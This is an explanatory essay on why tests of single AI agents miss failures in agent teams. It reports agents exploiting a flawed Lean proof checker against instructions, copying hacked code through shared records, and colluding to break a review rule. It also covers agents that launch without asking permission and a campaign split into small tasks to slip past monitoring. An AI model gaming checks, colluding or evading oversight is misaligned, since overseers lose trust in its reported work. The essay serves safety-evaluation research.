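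Ability also affects the two studies' results differently. No programmer could honestly pass all the tests on Vaid's problems, so greater skill did not remove the incentive to cheat. Hu and colleagues used difficult but solvable problems, and a program that solved the problem could not count as a confirmed hack. Low hacking rates in their study may also mean that a model failed to recognise or reproduce the trick. Vaid considers lack of ability an unlikely explanation for Opus 5.5's result, because the model identified and reported the faulty test every time.

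Models from the same developer can differ as much as models from different developers. With ten examples from the configuration-file source, the rate was 84.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither study supports a general ranking of developers. To settle the matter, researchers would have to run the same models under both sets of instructions and count the same acts as hacks.

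### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of agents may not be corrigible, meaning willing to let humans oversee them and switch them off, even if each agent is corrigible on its own. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough, and developers also need to test the agents together.

In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The human knows the true value of the action but sometimes chooses badly. Waiting lets the agent benefit from the human's knowledge, at the risk of the human's mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of acting follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratic the human is. The agent is willing to wait exactly when

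|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent that is unsure about the action therefore waits, and one that is confident enough goes ahead or switches itself off.

In the main example, two agents each manage one advertising campaign for the same firm. Each can launch its campaign, ask the manager or scrap the campaign. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's profit. If both run, they share a budget, so the firm earns 40% of the first campaign's profit plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent should ask the manager if its expected profit is between −0.5 and 0.5. When the other agent is switched off, each agent therefore prefers to ask, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching.

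When both agents are active and both ask permission, the first agent expects 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 from launching without asking. If it launches, the second agent expects 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. The first agent then expects −0.10, but asking would be worse, at −0.18. Both agents launching without permission is the only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random. This happens because an agent that asks gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

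The margins in this example are small, and the model leaves out communication between the agents. The example shows that the failure is possible but does not estimate how common it is among real systems. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible as a group. But this can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its own action, and there is an extra 0.15 if both agents act. When the other agent acts, the first agent's contribution rises to 0.55, above the 0.5 limit, and it stops waiting.

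Corrigibility differs from not hacking a reward, but the earlier example of the coder and reviewer has the same structure as the advertising example, except that honest work was also an equilibrium. The advertising example has no safe equilibrium, so a joint test would probably expose the problem quickly, while separate tests would miss it.

Groups can also become unsafe when no agent responds to incentives at all. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if it requires two abilities at once and each agent has one of them. Franco and Gershenson (2026) likewise conclude in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents individually proven safe can behave unsafely together.

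Anderson describes a real case of misuse rather than reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and hand them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign when the hackers split it up this way.

Testing the whole team as one large agent is sound and may reveal a good deal. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, found that failures such as conformity and collusion-like behaviour arose frequently in repeated trials, and that safeguards on individual agents alone could not prevent them. But a test of one team directly covers only that team, and there are a great many possible teams.

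### How many teams there are

Suppose developers have 20 models to choose from and build teams of five, with repeats allowed. If only the mix of models matters, the number of possible teams is

C(24, 5) = 42,504.

By the zero-failure bound, showing that one team hacks in at most 0.1% of runs takes about 3,000 runs with no hacking. Doing this for every team takes about 128 million runs. At ten minutes a run, that is more than 2,400 years of machine time, or about two and a half years on 1,000 machines. Each newly released model adds 10,626 teams, which need about 32 million more runs.

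These figures ignore which agent does which job. If the five places are different jobs, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible teams. The agents' order can matter even when the jobs are the same. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites research in which reordering the interacting agents substantially altered the group's decisions, even with the same models and prompts.

Testing only pairs would take far fewer runs, since 3,000 runs of each of the 210 pairs comes to 630,000. But some hacks need more than two agents. Suppose a submission requires approval from two reviewers, and the early exit succeeds only if neither reads the code. A test of the coder with one careless reviewer and one careful one would miss the hack, whichever reviewer was careless.

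A tester could instead draw a new team at random for every run. If 3,000 such runs produce no hacks, the tester can be 95% confident that the average hack rate across all teams is at most 0.1%. The protection this gives depends on what causes the hacking. If one particular model makes any team hack, it will turn up in about a fifth of the draws, and the tester will almost certainly discover the problem. If hacking requires one exact combination of five models, the tester has a 93% chance of never drawing it in 3,000 runs. The average hack rate would still be very low, but a company that deployed those five models would see hacks in every run.

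The experiments described above give some grounds for optimism, because much of the copying that Hu and colleagues observed depended on one strong source and one receptive target, a pair that would turn up fairly often in random draws of agents. But nobody has shown that all hacks have such simple causes.

### Earlier tests with unfamiliar partners

Researchers met this problem before language-model agents became common. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Agents that trained together developed private conventions for those hints. They scored very well with their training partners but often played badly with agents from another run of the same training method. Around 2020, researchers began to measure cross-play, in which they train several agents separately and score them in new pairs, because a high score with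 familiar partners did not prove that an agent could cooperate.

DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, extended this approach to a wide range of games, including ones in which the players' interests conflict. Developers train a group of agents in a game, then place some of them among background players they have not encountered before. A larger version followed in 2022 and a public contest in 2023. In 2024, a contest built on DeepMind's Concordia software applied the idea to language-model agents, which had to deal with unfamiliar characters in social situations described in text.

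These tests measure how well agents cooperate or how much they earn, and were not designed to find reward hacking. But a developer could adapt the method by reserving some co-players for testing. Vaid similarly recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

Testers can find hacks in far fewer runs by choosing the co-players deliberately. If Luna cheats 7% of the time alone, a tester needs 42 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. If it cheats 96% of the time when the record contains an accepted cheat, one run is enough. But a clean result with one carefully chosen co-player is weak evidence about how a model will behave with another. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, copied one source less than a fifth of the time and the other up to 85% of the time.

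## What can change between one test and the next?

A developer can choose the co-players for a test, but those co-players may behave differently a week later because they have learned from experience, received an update or read new work in the shared record. The tested agent then faces a different situation, even though nobody has changed the agent. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It means a test result describes the team only as it was on the day of the test.

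### How one agent's situation changes

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation partly by transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state after each action. When several agents act at once, the next state depends on all of their actions. From agent i's point of view, the transition probabilities are therefore an average over what the others might do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

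Here s is the current state, s′ the next state, aᵢ the agent's own action, a₋ᵢ the other agents' actions and π₋ᵢ their policies. The sum covers every combination of actions the others might take. Even if the environment's rules, P, stay the same, Pᵢ generally changes when π₋ᵢ does. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) notes that this is also known as the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that the agent's expected reward can change for the same reason, even if its own policy and the environment stay fixed.

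Suppose the reviewer in the coding team reads the code with probability q. Under the invented figures given earlier, honest work earns the coder 3 points an hour, and the early exit earns 5(1 − q). When the reviewer reads 90% of submissions, the early exit earns 0.5 points an hour. If the reviewer slips to reading 20%, it earns 4. The coder now earns more by hacking than by honest work, although its model, its instructions and the checker have not changed.

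If all the agents are learning, their policies may never settle. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, where one player favors paper, the other learns to play scissors, and the first then adapts. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes such a group as moving along a chain of joint policies, where each one determines the probabilities for the next, so a test samples only one of the joint policies in the chain.

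Agents built on language models can change without any training. Developers release new versions of the model, agents accumulate memories, the shared record grows, and operators replace team members. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the effect of memory on a coding agent. The agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, although its underlying model was unchanged.

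Shao and colleagues also found what they call deployment-time reward hacking. They wrote 40 case histories in which certain actions had earned good feedback, then gave each agent a new request where repeating those actions would be wrong. For example, a customer-service agent might learn that refunds bring high ratings and start offering them to customers who haven't asked. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the action that had worked before over the interests of the user or the business. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the problem arises in ordinary work. The experiments show that memory can invalidate a clean test result, but they involved only individual agents and so don't show how quickly this happens in a group.

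### One hundred agents and a flawed checker

A case from Google DeepMind shows how fast a group of agents can change. In September 2026, six of its researchers described a run in which 100 agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. Clark's *Import AI 472* and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* give detailed accounts.

The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Under their instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit. The agents could post on a bulletin board, message each other privately and read a library to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. The first agent to solve a problem kept the credit, and no other agent could then submit a solution.

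In the first 57 minutes of the run, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the checker. Lean lets users define their own notation, and the checker did not block this, so an agent could leave a theorem's text untouched but redefine its symbols to make the statement trivially true. The fake proofs passed and entered the library, where other agents studied and copied them. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

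The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Exploiters (9%) used the flaw despite their instructions. Converts (5%) hesitated or refused at first and then joined in. One of them reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", because cheats were passing without consequence. Whistleblowers (24%) refused to cheat, warned other agents and filed bug reports, but they could not remove fake proofs from the library, and nobody read the reports during the run. The other 62% never noticed and kept working on real proofs until the problems ran out.

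A 50-minute test of this team would have found no reward hacking, and a developer could have concluded that 100 agents had obeyed the rules on dozens of problems. But the exact timings come from one run. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, though neither account gives the time the agents took to find the flaw in those runs.

Without those timings, we can't tell whether several short tests could replace a long one. If the agents were equally likely to find the flaw at any moment, and took 57 minutes on average, a single 50-minute test would be clean about 42% of the time. Five such tests would all be clean only about 1% of the time. But prover-theta found the flaw after getting stuck, when the group had solved more than half of the problems. If agents look for flaws mainly after the easier problems have been solved, every 50-minute test may be clean, no matter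 how many the developer runs.

Prover-theta also saved the trick to its memory for future runs. If that memory carried over, the next run would not begin with 57 minutes of honest work.

### When a small share of hacked work grows

The DeepMind case shows that an exploit can spread through a library, but not what makes it spread or die out. Hu and colleagues studied this with chains of six coding agents. In each chain, all six agents used the same model, and only the first saw passing programs from a source trained to hack. Each later agent saw passing programs from the agent before it. The programs an agent saw always came from tasks other than its own.

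On the full set of tasks, hacks generally became rarer along the chain because honest programs that passed the checker diluted them. The researchers then restricted the chains to hard tasks, which the model solved in at most half of its unaided attempts. On these tasks, hacking persisted in several chains, and it increased with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the early exit. The agents also changed the hack as they passed it on, placing the early exit inside otherwise normal code and adding comments to justify it. These comments became more persuasive along the chain.

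Hu and colleagues summarise the process with a propagation factor,

R = kθ₁/u₀.

Each agent sees k earlier programs, all of which passed the flawed checker. θ₁ is the probability that the agent submits a successful hack if exactly one of those programs is hacked. If none of those programs is hacked, u₀ is the probability that the agent submits a program that passes but is not a confirmed hack.

The formula follows from counting what each round adds to the pool of passing programs. Suppose a small share x of the pool is hacked. An agent that sees k programs will see one hack with probability about kx, so it produces a new hack with probability about kxθ₁. It produces other passing work with probability about u₀. The hacked share of the next pool is therefore about kxθ₁/u₀, or Rx. A small share grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Better programmers have a higher u₀, which lowers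 R if their willingness to copy stays the same.

Suppose two teams start with hacks in 0.1% of their passing work, but one has R = 1.5 and the other has R = 0.8. A tester examines 300 passing submissions from each team. The table assumes that the submissions are independent and that each round multiplies the share of work with hacks by exactly R.

| Rounds since start | Hacked share, R = 1.5 | Chance of a clean test | Hacked share, R = 0.8 | Chance of a clean test |
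|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 74% | 0.1% | 74% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 22% | 0.04% | 88% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 95% |
| 12 | 13% | almost 0 | 0.007% | 98% |

At the start, the two teams are indistinguishable on the test. Twelve rounds later, one team hacks in about 13% of its passing work and the other has almost stopped hacking. The 13% is a rough figure because the approximation becomes less accurate as the share grows.

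A tester can estimate R by planting a hack instead of waiting for one to appear. Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one hacked program and four correct ones, and measured how often it copied the hack. On hard tasks, they estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked program included a comment justifying the hack, and below 1 when it had only the bare exit command. R therefore depends on how the hack is presented as well as on the model. A test using only the bare command would have predicted decay, which would have been wrong once agents began adding comments.

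The confidence interval is also too wide for useful forecasts. A hacked share that starts at 0.1% reaches 0.3% after three rounds at 1.44 and about 25% after three rounds at 6.34.

In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues mixed correct programs into the pool. They calculated that growth in hacking should stop once these made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacking grew with no added programs, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. These results fit the theory and support the dilution mechanism, but each condition had only three chains.

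Even a reliable estimate of R below 1 would not show that a team is safe. The theorem assumes that agents never hack without seeing a hack first, but Vaid's agents sometimes did. It also applies only when the share of hacks is small. Agents that ignore one hacked example may copy when they see three, so hacking can still become widespread in a team where rare hacks die out, if the team starts with enough hacks.

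### Longer attempts and later versions

The chains gave each agent one attempt per task. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues let agents revise a failed program for up to eight rounds, using the checker's error messages. GPT-5.5 hacked in under 1% of first attempts. When its first attempt failed, it went on to hack in 14.5% of cases with three examples from the configuration-file source, and in 24.9% with ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.8% to 12.8% with three examples, and from 3.8% to 19.2% with ten.

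The later percentages count only tasks on which the first attempt failed, and those are probably harder. This selection can also lower the percentage. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of first attempts but in only 17.9% of the feedback cases, partly because a successful hack passes the checker and leaves no failure to revise. GPT-5.5's results also varied by about nine percentage points between random seeds, but its increase is large enough to show that testing only first attempts can miss most of what a model does after several failures.

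A co-player can also become more persuasive between tests. After six steps of the Gemini chain, Hu and colleagues used the last agent's programs as a new source. With ten examples, Qwen3-235B hacked in 87.1% of submissions, compared with 15.6% when it saw the original source's early exits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 14.7% to 83.2%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 1.4%. For some models, a clean or nearly clean result with the original source would have been out of date within six steps.

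### Collusion that takes several episodes to form

Shi and colleagues (2026) designed a game to study how agents come to break a rule together. Two agents each check a piece of code, exchange short messages about their work, and then accept or reject each other's result. The rule says that an agent may accept only after seeing the other's complete log. The logs are too long for the message channel, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But an agent gets 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work, and accepting usually scores higher. The pair colludes when both agents accept. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that Shi and colleagues saw this in 94% of runs across 10 models.

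Cahyono used the same game to study what happens after collusion has formed. He counts collusion as formed the second time both agents accept. New agents usually begin by following the rule. Within five episodes, collusion had formed in 2 of 15 new pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents, 4 of 15 pairs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents, and all 15 pairs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents. A short test that starts with empty memories would therefore make some models look much less likely to collude than they are.

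Once collusion had formed, removing the reward for it often failed to end it. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and continued from it under different conditions. When he told the agents that rewards had stopped, the Luna pairs still colluded in 56% of episodes, the DeepSeek pairs in 100% and the Gemini pairs in 97%. When he also erased both agents' memories, collusion stopped completely. So two teams with the same models, instructions and incentives can behave in opposite ways because of what they remember.

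Replacing a team member did not reliably stop collusion either. When the reward continued and a colluding Luna agent got a new partner of the same model, the pair colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for two new agents. When the new partner was a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. A developer who removes an offending agent and tests its replacement alone would learn little about how the replacement will behave with the remaining agent.

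The study is small, with 15 saved histories for each of three models. The game also gives agents an unusually strong reason to break the rule, because accepting good work always breaks it. Most jobs offer an honest way to succeed, so the 94% figure may be far above the rate in ordinary teams.

Changing which agents take part can also make collusion less likely. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language-model agents set prices in a simulated market. Two sellers told to value long-term profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. Replacing one of them with an agent that used Q-learning, a simpler form of reinforcement learning, cut the increase to between 2% and 8%. With five language-model sellers, lasting collusion did not appear before the experiment ended. Because adding sellers had also slowed collusion, a longer experiment might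 have ended differently.

### Patching until the test is clean

Repeating a test may not account for these changes, because developers usually repeat a test after it has found a problem. They fix the problem, run the same scenarios again, and continue until the test finds no problems.

Suppose a team of agents hacks in 1% of all scenarios, always the same ones. A test with 300 randomly chosen scenarios will contain about three of them. The developer finds these three and blocks the trick in each. A second test on the same 300 scenarios is certain to find no hacks, but the hack rate on new scenarios is still almost 1%. If the developer had instead repaired the flaw in the checker that made all the hacks possible, the second test would have had the same result. The developer can tell the two repairs apart only by testing on new scenarios.

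Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites evidence from the competition company Kaggle, which scored entries repeatedly on one hidden dataset and finally on an unused one. Comparing the scores often showed that entrants had fitted their models to the first dataset.

In a follow-up paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how large the error can be. They generated 10,000 columns of random numbers and a set of labels unrelated to them, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They then chose 500 columns that happened to be correlated with the labels in both the training data and the test data, and combined them into a prediction rule. On the same test data, the rule appeared to be more than 63% accurate.

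Some error remains even if the developer draws new scenarios every time. A version that hacks in 1% of scenarios has a 4.9% chance of passing a 300-scenario test. If the developer tries up to ten such versions and releases the first that passes, there is about a 40% chance of releasing one. Bringing this below 5% takes 525 scenarios per test, which most developers could run.

With a fixed set of scenarios, the risk of a misleading result depends on how much the developer learns from each failure. Dwork and colleagues prove that if earlier results could have taken N different forms, this risk rises by at most a factor of N. If a separate group keeps the scenarios secret and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass, then every version before the current one must have failed, so the earlier results could have taken only one form. The risk then only adds up over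 the versions tried, much as it does with new scenarios. But a report that names three failures out of 300 could take about 4.5 million forms, and multiplying 4.9% by 4.5 million gives an upper limit far above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

This is a worst case, and developers who make general repairs will do much better. They also need to see the failures to understand them. A reasonable compromise is to use one set of scenarios to find and fix problems, and to keep another for a final test that the developer runs only once.

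### What more frequent testing would fix

Testing more often shortens the time a result is out of date. How often is enough depends on how many rounds of interaction the team completes between tests. At R = 1.5, the hacked share doubles about every 1.7 rounds, so a team that completes 12 rounds a day could go from 0.1% to 13% between daily tests. In the DeepMind run, even hourly tests might have found the exploit only after the agents had used it on every remaining problem.

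Retesting after each model update is practical. A clean test of 3,000 runs, enough to support a bound of 0.1% on the cheating rate, takes about 21 machine-days at ten minutes a run. But a team's shared record changes with every job. A team that completes 200 jobs a day would need 600,000 test runs a day, on more than 4,000 machines, to support the same bound after each job. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat more than doubled Luna's cheating rate, so the developer cannot safely skip most of these tests by assuming that a single new entry makes no difference.

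Another option is to run a few tests continuously and watch for a shift in the results. Statisticians call this change-point detection, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses it for teams of learning agents. Continuous testing can give an early warning, but usually not before the first harm. Suppose the company runs 20 tests a day with up-to-date copies of the team's memory and record, while the real team completes 200 jobs. If hacks are equally common in tests and real jobs, and the detector misses none, an average of ten real hacks will occur before a test finds one. This is true whether the hack rate is 1% or 0.01%, because a lower rate delays the real hacks and their discovery equally.

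The company could instead prevent the team from changing. If it freezes the models and starts every job with the same memory and record, a test result remains valid until the next update, as long as the jobs stay similar. But the agents then cannot learn from each other's work, and that learning may be the reason for using a team. A less restrictive rule would let the record grow, but for no more rounds than it did in the test. If the test covered 12 rounds from an empty record, the company would clear the real record after every 12 rounds.

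Cahyono's results support such resets, since erasing both memories ended collusion in every history. But new pairs can start colluding again if the reward still favours it, so the resets would have to continue indefinitely. Removing the cause worked better. When he told colluding agents that the channel could now carry complete logs, and planted faulty work for them to judge, the Luna and DeepSeek agents each accepted 0 of 45 faulty cases, and the Gemini agents accepted 2 of 45. Cahyono could make this repair because he knew what had caused the collusion, but a developer whose test found no problem would not know there was anything to repair.

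## Can a harmful equilibrium exist that tests almost never reach?

A team may have a stable pattern of hacking that it has never entered. The coder and reviewer described earlier have both a hacking equilibrium and an honest one. Under the same rules and rewards, the pair can end up in either, depending on how the two agents start and on chance.

### A group with a tipping point

Suppose ten agents review each other's work, and each submission goes to a random member of the group. Honest work earns 0, which serves as the baseline. A hacked submission earns 4 if the reviewer is also a hacker and lets it through, and loses 1 if the reviewer is honest and rejects it. If x is the share of agents hacking, a hack earns on average

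4x − (1 − x) = 5x − 1.

Hacking therefore beats honest work once x exceeds 0.2. A lone hacker has x = 0.1 and loses 0.5 on average, so honest work by all ten agents is an equilibrium. Hacking by all ten is also an equilibrium, because each earns 4 and would drop to 0 by going back to honest work.

Assume that each agent starts by hacking with probability 2%, independently of the others. After the first round, every agent looks at the share that hacked and chooses whatever that share would have made more profitable, with ties going to honest work. If two agents start by hacking, a hack earns exactly 0 and both give up. If three do, a hack earns 0.5 and the whole group switches to hacking. The chance of at least three initial hackers is

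1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ − 45 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.00086,

so about one group in 1,160 tips. A developer who runs 1,000 such groups has a 42% chance of seeing none of them tip.

About 180 of the 1,000 test runs would contain at least one hack, but most of those hacks would fail and disappear after one round. The developer might conclude that peer review works, which is true as long as no more than two agents hack at once.

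The tipping rate is very sensitive to the starting probability. At 5% instead of 2%, about one group in 87 tips, and the chance of seeing no tipping in 1,000 runs is about 1 in 100,000.

The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions. If each agent counted itself in the share, it would join when it saw two hackers, because it would be the third, and about one group in 62 would tip. The calculation also assumes that agents start hacking independently, but ten copies of one model are likely to start hacking on the same tasks. In the extreme case, where either all ten start by hacking or none does, one group in 50 tips at the same 2% starting probability.

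### Results from one group size do not carry over to another

The table uses the same payoffs with different numbers of agents. In the last column, the payoff depends on the number of hackers rather than their share, so three hackers are enough in a group of any size.

| Agents | Hackers needed if the share must exceed 20% | Groups that tip, 2% start | Groups that tip, 5% start | Groups that tip, 2% start, if three hackers are always enough |
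|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,160 | 1 in 87 | 1 in 1,160 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 140 |
| 50 | 11 | 1 in 270 million | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 13 |

In a group of four, a single hacker is a quarter of the group and benefits from hacking, so honest work is not an equilibrium. In a group of 50, eleven agents have to start hacking at the same time, which almost never happens. Adding even one agent can make a group much less likely to tip into hacking. A group of nine needs only two hackers and tips about once in 76 tries, fifteen times as often as a group of ten.

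Large groups are safer here only because the starting probability is below the tipping point. If each agent had a 25% chance of hacking at the start, about 47% of groups of ten and about 85% of groups of 100 would tip. The initial share of hackers varies less in a large group, so it is more likely to be close to 25%, which is above the tipping point.

The last column shows the opposite pattern to the others. The two rules give identical results for groups of ten, so a test at that size could not distinguish them. Which rule applies depends on how the agents influence each other. If each agent reads a small sample of the shared record, the share of hacks in the record matters. If each agent reads the whole record and a few examples are enough to persuade it, the number of hacks matters, and every added agent makes tipping more likely.

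### How long a group can stay honest

So far, the example has allowed hacking by chance only in the first round. Suppose instead that agents can occasionally try the less profitable action in any round. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) studied a model of this kind, in which players respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. He proved that when mistakes are very rare, the group typically spends almost all its time in one particular equilibrium over the long run. He called this equilibrium stochastically stable.

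The method amounts to counting how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. In the group of ten, honest work ends if three agents hack at once, while hacking ends only if at least eight do honest work at once. Hacking is harder to leave, so it is the stochastically stable equilibrium, even though every group in the example probably starts out honest.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob reached a related result in 1993. In their model, experimentation and short-sighted choice lead players to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a two-action game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose action earns more when the other players are split evenly between the two. If half the group hacks, a hack earns 1.5, so hacking is also risk-dominant.

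These long-run predictions leave open how long the long run is. The next table gives the average waits for the group of ten.

| Chance that an agent deviates in a round | Average wait before an honest group tips | Average wait before a hacking group returns to honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87 rounds | 620 million rounds |
| 2% | 1,160 rounds | 900 billion rounds |
| 1% | 8,800 rounds | 230 trillion rounds |
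| 0.1% | 8.4 million rounds | 2 × 10²² rounds |

At 0.1%, with ten-minute rounds, an honest group would stay honest for about 160 years on average. If a thousand tests were run for 12 rounds each, there would be a 0.14% chance that a group would switch to hacking in any of them. Under the theory, hacking would still be the group's long-run behaviour.

Waiting times also depend on who interacts with whom. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that history largely determines how people play over any finite period in large populations where anyone can meet anyone, but that evolutionary forces may determine the outcome when players interact only with a few neighbours.

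Suppose the agents in the example are arranged in a circle, and only the two nearest agents on each side review a submission. One hacker is then a quarter of each neighbour's reviewers, which is above the tipping point, so all four neighbours start hacking and the hacking spreads around the circle. If each agent has a 2% chance of starting as a hacker, 18% of groups of ten tip, and a group of 1,000 is practically certain to. If all 1,000 agents review each other instead, tipping is practically impossible, because it would take 201 initial hackers and only 20 are expected.

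Sandholm surveyed three classes of models whose predictions do not depend on history and argued that only the local-interaction models are credible. Developers should therefore be cautious about using stochastic stability to predict what a fully connected group will do within a year.

The prediction also assumes that agents deviate equally often in both equilibria. Suppose agents in the group of ten try hacking 2% of the time when the group is honest, but try honest work 40% of the time when the group is hacking, because their training makes them uneasy about hacking. A hacking group would then return to honest work after about 81 rounds on average, and the group would be honest roughly 93% of the time. To make a prediction for a real team, a developer would have to measure how the agents behave after the group has switched to hacking. A test that never reaches that state cannot measure this.

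### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Sellers in a market can settle on competitive prices or on high ones. High prices are stable if each seller expects the others to punish a price cut. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a standard economic model of a market with a few sellers. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited period and then gradually returned to cooperation. The result held with different numbers of sellers, with unequal costs or demand, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

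Critics object that real markets are far more complicated than the model, and that the algorithms need hundreds of thousands of pricing rounds to settle. At one price change a day, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 270 years. This is a good reason to doubt that shops' algorithms will learn to collude by trial and error on live customers, but a weaker one if companies first train their algorithms in simulation, where rounds run quickly. Because the algorithms learn slowly, a short test could also miss the collusion entirely.

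The punishments are evidence against another objection, that prices may stay high only because the algorithms have failed to learn how to compete. We would not expect such a seller to react to a rival's price cut and later return to high prices.

The objection about training time is weaker for agents built on language models, because they do not need to learn pricing from scratch. In the market experiment by Keppo and colleagues described earlier, a developer who tested only a market with five such sellers might have missed the collusion that two sellers reached.

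Price collusion, like the cartels in Vending Bench Arena, is reward hacking only if the company wants its agents to trade lawfully. Otherwise it is a related collective failure that harms customers. The pricing experiments are therefore good evidence that learning agents can settle into a harmful equilibrium, but not evidence of how often coding agents will hack their checkers.

### Conventions that a minority can overturn

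Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how language-model agents settle on a shared name. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents from a group of 24 each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its last five interactions and did not know that it belonged to a group. Even so, the groups settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. After that, a group normally kept its letter indefinitely.

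Some letters won more often than others, even when agents with empty memories had no preference. Agents running Llama 3.1 that chose between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time at first, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third interaction they picked it about 56% of the time, because they responded differently to histories that were the same except that the letters were swapped. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose M 55% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 15% of the time. A test of single agents on their first move would have missed this bias.

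Ashery and colleagues then tested how hard it was to overturn a settled convention. They added agents that always used the other letter and looked for the smallest share of the group that would convert the rest. That share ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In one case, a group running Llama 3.1 abandoned its less favoured letter without any of these added agents.

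This result is relevant to reward hacking because it shows that a few agents that never change their behaviour can move a whole group from one equilibrium to another, and that the number required varies enormously. The agents were not reward hacking, since they earned points for agreeing and did agree.

In the threshold game, one agent that always hacks raises the chance of tipping from 1 in 1,160 to 1 in 76, because only two of the other nine agents have to hack too. Two such agents raise it to about 1 in 7, and three make it certain. A tester can therefore learn far more about the tipping point by planting agents that always hack than by running the ordinary team again. Listing the game's equilibria can't replace this method in general, because doing so is computationally hard in large games.

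### The same model in groups of different sizes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the same naming game to measure the effect of group size. Running a language model for every choice in a very large group would be too expensive, so they gave each of four models all 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions and recorded how likely it was to pick each of two words. They then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. The results closely matched those from groups of real language-model agents. According to Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, the simulated groups ranged from two agents to a million.

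When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. Someone who tested only the largest groups would not have known that agents could settle on "White", as 40% of the groups of three did.

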